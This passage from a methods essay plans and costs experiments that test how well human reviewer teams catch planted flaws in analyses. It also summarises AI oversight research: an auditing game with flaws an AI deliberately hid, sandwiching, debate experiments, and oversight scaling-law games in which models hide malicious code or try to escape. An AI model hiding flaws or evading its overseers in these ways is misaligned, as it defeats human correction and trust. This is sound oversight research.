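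It also helps to compare the price of a single review with what institutions spend. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce an economics study, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editor, who checks authors' data and code. In the example study, a lone review costs $150 and a team review $2,700 at the higher rate. A condition costing about $750, such as one person working for five hours, would be closer to the data editor's checks than either.

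### Saving reviewer hours

Lone reviewers cost so much less than teams that using equal numbers of each wastes money. A study with 96 lone reviewers and 32 teams estimates the difference between the conditions as precisely as one with 48 of each, if results vary equally in both conditions. Both studies need 192 people, but the unequal one takes 13,440 hours instead of 18,240. The factorial also takes 13,440 hours, so researchers can choose between it and the unequal design based on what they want to know.

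With unequal groups, the study has more reports to score. Scoring them would cost about $45,000 under the earlier assumptions, which is small compared with the $720,000 saved in pay at the higher rate or the $240,000 saved at the lower one. With only 32 teams, losing one also matters more, and the study will provide less information about how much teams differ.

Giving each unit fewer analyses saves even more. As the sample-size calculations showed, a team's tenth result adds less information than its first. If everyone reviews ten analyses, five of them flawed, instead of 20, the hours halve but the smallest detectable gain rises only from 15 points to about 17.

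| Design | Reviewer hours | Smallest gain it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 48 lone reviewers and 48 teams, 20 analyses each | 18,240 | 15 points |
| 96 lone reviewers and 32 teams, 20 analyses each | 13,440 | 15 points |
| 48 lone reviewers and 48 teams, ten analyses each | 9,120 | 17 points |
| 96 lone reviewers and 32 teams, ten analyses each | 6,720 | 17 points |

The study should keep all 20 analyses but give different halves to different units, so that the result doesn't rest on only five flaws. Each team member would then work for a week and a half instead of three weeks, so the study would provide less evidence about fatigue and practice. Removing only sound analyses would also save hours, but it would make the share of flawed analyses even less realistic.

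Cutting the teams' time from six hours per analysis to three would save nearly as much as halving the number of analyses. But it would be a bad way to save money, because the study is meant to test what reviewers can do with more time.

### What a cheap pilot can decide

Researchers can't reliably use a small pilot to decide which conditions to abandon as hopeless. Suppose eight teams and eight lone reviewers each review all 20 analyses, which takes 3,040 hours and costs $456,000 at $150 an hour. The teams will do no better than the lone reviewers in about one pilot in eight even if full review really adds 15 points, and they will look better half the time if it adds nothing.

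Pilots can also mislead researchers about how hard the tasks are. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size for the laboratory trial by assuming that 19% of participants without AI and 40% with it would complete the core tasks. Only 7% without AI and 5% with it did, so the trial had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect. They say the tasks were much harder than experts and pilot testing had suggested, and recommend larger pilots or longer trials.

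The auditing game's practice round used deliberately simple models. Taylor and colleagues report that reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked on these models but failed in the final game. Researchers who run a pilot with easier flaws than the main study could similarly conclude that a weak set of tools is good enough.

A pilot with only lone reviewers would cost less than the full study and show how many flaws people catch on their own. If twelve people each spent an hour on each of the 20 analyses, the pilot would take 240 hours and cost $36,000 at the higher rate. If they caught 90% of the flaws, teams would have almost no room to do better, and the researchers would need harder flaws before spending anything on teams. If nobody caught a particular flaw, the researchers could check that it is possible to find.

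### AI reviewers, shared flaws and paid staff

**AI reviewers.** AI systems can do some of this checking before any person sees the packages. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for problems in their tasks by examining preliminary AI runs, having people and AI try to break the tasks, and having a person attempt each one. The best AI system in their study cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Even at that price, running it once on each of the 40 candidate packages would cost about $11,000.

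An AI run may reveal a missing file, a flaw that no longer changes the result, or a real error in a supposedly sound analysis. But, as with any other tool, researchers shouldn't discard flaws just because the AI found them. An AI's catch rate also predicts people's catch rate poorly, so an AI run can't replace the pilot in which reviewers work alone.

Research groups could save money by sharing a set of flaws. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describe libraries of standard tasks as one emerging solution among researchers who run such trials. If four groups shared the $120,000 set of packages, each would save $90,000. That is a small part of a $3.68 million study, but it could decide whether a small group can run a study at all. The groups could also combine their results. Four groups with eight teams and 24 lone reviewers each would match the 32 teams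 and 96 lone reviewers above.

However, all four would depend on the same ten flaws, so their agreement would be weak evidence about other flaws. Wider sharing also increases the risk of a leak. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks private so that AI systems can't learn them, and a group that wants the shared packages should agree to keep them private too.

**Work already paid for.** Embedding the study in an organisation's ordinary work saves the wages for reviews that staff would have done anyway. But when someone reviews an analysis with a planted flaw, a colleague still has to review the unaltered version. In the example study, these repeat reviews would take 9,120 hours, half the original total, and the employer might want compensation for them.

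The researchers would also give up some control. Different teams would review different packages, as at Lucent, so differences in difficulty would make the comparison less precise. The employer might not let the researchers randomly assign who works alone, and the results would come from a single organisation. An institution that wants to know how well its own staff review may accept these limits. For a general test of the short-session objection, it is better to borrow staff on their normal salaries and give them the study's own packages.

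### What to buy first

With about $60,000, researchers should borrow a tested set of packages, because making 20 at the rate above would use up the whole budget. They should first run an AI system on the packages and repair anything broken. They can then randomly assign 24 people to work alone on ten analyses each, half for one hour per analysis and half for six. At $50 an hour, this costs $42,000 in pay, plus about $12,000 for scoring. The estimated difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 24 points either way, so the study could detect only a very large benefit from extra time. But it would show whether one-hour reviewers miss many flaws, and whether six-hour reviewers are still finding flaws in their last few hours.

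Researchers with about $750,000 should hire 96 lone reviewers and 32 teams, and give each ten of the 20 analyses. At $50 an hour, the reviewers cost $336,000. Twenty new packages, scoring, tools, the dropout allowance and two coordinators for a year bring the total to about $740,000. The researchers should prepare the packages first, then run the AI checks and hire a few one-hour reviewers, so that they can replace unsuitable flaws before they hire the teams. If the critics expect time, teams and tools to help separately, a factorial design would take the same number of reviewer hours.

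A $3 million budget should go first towards paying $150 an hour, to attract the experienced professionals the critics have in mind. It should then fund a third condition in which 48 people work alone for six hours per analysis, to test whether the teams are necessary. With ten analyses per unit, 40 candidate packages and four coordinators, this study would cost about $2.25 million.

The remaining $750,000 should go towards repeating the study with the flaws held back from the first one, preferably with staff on loan from an employer. The repeat would show whether the result holds for different flaws. The researchers could instead hire more teams for the original study to meet the stricter 0.5% threshold, but those teams would review the same flaws.

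## What the results would show about real institutions

The example study will give researchers catch rates and false alarm rates for lone reviewers and for teams, and a record of when each team found each flaw. The short-session objection is about banks, regulators and AI companies, so answering it also requires an argument that connects these figures to what such organisations catch.

### What each outcome would support

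Suppose lone reviewers catch 40% of the flaws, while teams catch 70% and are still finding new ones in the sixth hour. The critics would be right that the one-hour figure was too low. Even the 70% would understate what an institution could catch if it had time for longer reviews.

If the teams catch only 44% and find almost nothing after the third hour, the result counts against the objection, at least for reviews of this length. How strongly it counts depends on what the teams did in the last three hours. If the logs show that they kept trying new checks, more time would probably not have helped. If they stopped looking because they thought they had finished, they might have found more had a manager sent them back to work.

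The gain may also come almost entirely from tool-visible flaws. Suppose the catch rate rises from 65% to 95% for tool-visible flaws and from 15% to 17% for tool-silent ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises from 40% to 56%. That would seem to support the critics, but an institution could get most of the gain by requiring one employee to run the software and read its warnings. An institution that already does this would gain only about one percentage point overall from the extra people and hours.

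A higher catch rate is weaker evidence of better reviewing if false alarms also rise. If teams catch 60% of the flaws and object to 37% of the sound analyses, while lone reviewers catch 40% and object to 20%, the teams may be no better at telling flawed analyses from sound ones. The signal detection model described earlier predicts roughly this difference if the teams are only more willing to object. In an institution that reviews 1,000 packages a month, 20 of them flawed, the teams would catch four more flaws and raise about 167 more false alarms, all of which somebody would have to investigate.

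Finally, teams that meet may catch no more than nominal teams, whose members work separately and have their reports pooled. The objection would still hold, because an institution can employ three people instead of one, but those people would not need to meet. Researchers could also estimate what groups catch by pooling the reports from existing one-person studies, at almost no cost.

### When nobody catches a flaw

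A catch rate of zero doesn't prove that reviewers can never find such flaws. The *rule of three* gives a rough upper limit. If something happens in none of n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. For 30 trials, the limit is 10%. The exact calculation asks which catch rate would produce 30 misses in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

The limit is much weaker if the 30 trials come from three teams that each missed ten flaws. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 30 results carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 25%. The researchers would also have to take the correlation from another study, because results that are all zero don't show how much teams differ. If 30 separate teams all missed one flaw, the 10% limit would hold, but only for that flaw.

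### From a three-person team to an institution

The teams in the example study lack several things that help real institutions. A regulator has the authority to demand the hospital's original records and block a drug until it gets them. Its staff remember, or can look up, what went wrong with similar analyses last year. They can hire an outside specialist, and they receive incident reports from doctors who notice a treatment isn't working as promised.

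The teams also avoid some of the pressures that make review worse in real institutions. Nobody urgently needs their answer, and no client will leave if they reject an analysis. A reviewer at a bank, by contrast, may know that her own department chose the AI system and that her manager has promised savings from it.

These differences can outweigh the gain from a better review. Suppose teams in the study catch 60% of flaws. An institution gives 30% of its packages this full review and the rest a quick look that catches 15% of flaws. Managers overrule one correct rejection in ten. The institution then stops 0.9 × (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 15%), or about 26%, of the flaws. If incident reports later expose a third of the remaining flaws, the total rises to about 50%, but by then people have relied on the flawed analyses.

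The objection concerns what institutions *can* catch, so the 60% would support it even if the 26% described what happens in practice. Someone deciding whether to rely on human review needs the 26% figure. Researchers can narrow the gap between the two figures by giving some teams a log of the AI system's past mistakes, or by paying some teams a bonus for finishing early. Authority and commercial pressure are harder to imitate because no participant's career depends on the verdict.

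### From the flaws tested to those that matter

A high catch rate can be misleading if a few flaws cause most of the damage. Suppose nine of the ten flaws would each cost an institution $10,000 and the tenth would cost $5 million. A team that finds the first nine has a catch rate of 90% but prevents less than 2% of the losses. Researchers can report the share of expected damage that reviewers prevent, though with ten flaws that share depends almost entirely on the worst one.

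The most damaging flaws may also be unlike anything in the study. Planters can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and natural flaws enter the ground truth only after somebody has noticed them. A catch rate for faulty merges and misused statistical tests is decent evidence about other errors of those kinds, but weak evidence about a kind of error nobody has seen before, or about one that an AI system has deliberately hidden, as in the auditing game.

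### From today's AI to planners that exceed their reviewers

Some AI safety researchers worry about future systems that plan better than any of their human reviewers. The example study can't test this case directly, because its experts have to confirm every flaw, and nobody could do that for a plan that no expert fully understands.

*Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to study a smaller version of the problem. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less expert group supervises the model, using the methods the researchers want to test. The experts take no part until the end, when they judge how well the less expert group did. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable health advice from a model, and doctors would check the advice.

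*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified test. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with an AI model's help, then answered different ones without it.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% |
| People with the model | 75.4% |
| Experts (published estimate) | 90% |

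The assisted participants closed more than half of the gap between their own score and the experts'. They also became too confident. When a confidence-weighted vote put the group at 99% certainty, the group was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues warn against extrapolating from these results to more capable systems. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do with a planner that outperforms every expert. They also left out the best of the five participants, who scored 84% without help, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. The model is long out of date, but *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design to study people with little software expertise who direct an AI system to write programs.

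In the example study, researchers could add teams of students from unrelated fields. If students with six hours catch as many flaws as professionals with one, extra time can make up for that much missing expertise. Under Cotra's rules, however, the students couldn't consult experts or anything experts had written, so they couldn't search the web. This removes a resource that critics say institutions have. The restriction is appropriate because, although an institution can hire a statistician to check today's AI, it couldn't hire anyone who knows more than a planner that surpasses every expert.

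The analogy is limited because a student could learn the missing statistics from a textbook, and some people can already recognise the flaws. Success would show that reviewers can sometimes supervise work beyond their own ability, but not how far beyond it that work can be.

### Oversight scaling laws

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent. In one, the opponent hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer tries to detect it. Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use:

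chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the gap is zero and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points. Engels and colleagues estimated how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

They used the results to predict the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would work only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps, and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the predicted success rates were:

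| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden traitor) | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. Success rates generally fall as the gap widens.

No people took part, so these figures don't show what a human team with weeks of time would catch. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that prompting a model to act deceptively is a weak substitute for a model that really is deceptive. The predictions also depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the models tested.

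Their approach is more useful to a review study than their percentages. Researchers could have three increasingly strong AI models plant flaws and see whether the teams' catch rate falls. If the rate goes from 60% to 50% to 40%, the 50% average would be a poor forecast for the next model. If extra time helps less against each stronger model, the short-session objection may be right today but wrong in a few years.

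### Human and AI judges of debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people against a stronger AI. They analysed 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI system argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

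The gain is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds. The judges began below chance, partly because the researchers recruited many people with a mistaken general belief about the topic. If the debate had only made them doubt that belief and guess, they would still have reached 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, too few to establish that 57.6% is better than guessing.

When the researchers didn't instruct the weaker AI judges to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Both were still more accurate than the people, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. The study therefore gives some evidence that people can learn from a debate between stronger systems, but none that people judge better than weaker AI models.

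Another experiment suggests when criticism helps an AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one AI model propose answers to programming or logic problems, another criticise them, and a weaker model judge them. In three of five combinations of models, the criticism helped the judge accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but researchers could check for the same two conditions in human teams with an AI assistant.

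Carro and colleagues also tested groups of people. When they combined the judges' separate votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). This fits the earlier results on nominal teams, though a few minutes of discussion is a poor test of what colleagues achieve in weeks.

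None of these results can safely be applied to planners. The judges chose between two factual statements, which the researchers had written themselves and had not asked experts to verify. A factory design, by contrast, may contain thousands of connected decisions, and both debaters might overlook or conceal the same fatal one.

### The demand for a larger study

Critics can object to any result from the example study on the grounds that institutions have more than three people and six hours. The objection is sometimes fair, particularly if teams were still finding flaws when their time ran out, but the results can also show how much more time an institution would need. Suppose teams catch 52% of flaws in six hours and each doubling of the time adds four percentage points. Reaching 80% would take seven doublings, or 768 hours per team member for a single package. That is about 19 weeks of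 full-time work, which an institution might spend on a nuclear reactor but not on a routine report.

If the teams do well, defenders of short studies, too, can dismiss the result by saying that the flaws were too easy. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on more than the thresholds suggested earlier.

### Agreeing in advance

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe *adversarial collaboration* as scientists who disagree jointly designing decisive tests. A well-known example concerns two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system are connected.

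Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers to design a test of the two theories. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the study had 256 participants, and the two sides had agreed on what would count as passing or failing. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronised activity at the back. The researchers found neither. They declined to name a winner, and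 supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation.

The agreement didn't end the dispute, but neither side could deny having made a prediction that failed. Discussion alone may achieve less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger of AI over the next century discussed it extensively without dramatically changing their views. Their forecasts will take decades to check, while a review study can produce an answer within a year or two.

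For the example study, critics and defenders of short studies could sign an agreement like this:

| Result | What both sides will say |
|---|---|
| Teams catch at least 20 points more, including at least 10 points more of the tool-silent flaws, and false alarms rise by no more than 10 points | One-hour studies understate what institutions can catch, and defenders will stop using them as estimates of it |
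| Teams catch less than 10 points more | Three people with six hours do little better than one person with one hour, and critics will stop blaming low scores on short sessions |
| Teams catch at least 20 points more, but less than 10 points more of the tool-silent flaws, and false alarms rise by no more than 10 points | The objection holds mainly for flaws that tools already flag |
| Anything else | The study is undecided, and both sides will support a repeat with the held-back flaws |

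Before they sign, both sides should know how likely the study is to settle their disagreement. With 48 teams and 48 lone reviewers, a true gain of 25 points would produce a measured gain of at least 20 about five times in six. If the true gain is 15 points, there is about a two-thirds chance that the measured gain will fall between 10 and 20 points, which would leave the disagreement unresolved.

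Each side should also state how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose the critics give the result in the first row a 70% chance and the defenders give it 15%. If that result occurs, an onlooker who had found both sides equally credible should be about 82% confident in the critics' view (0.70 / 0.85).

The agreement needs a rule that keeps critics from endlessly demanding more people or time. They could accept three people and six hours as a fair test unless the catch rate rose by at least five points in the last two hours. In return, defenders would approve the flaws in advance and agree not to call them too easy later. A neutral group would run and score the study. Both sides could publish their own interpretations after signing a joint statement that named the row the result fell into.
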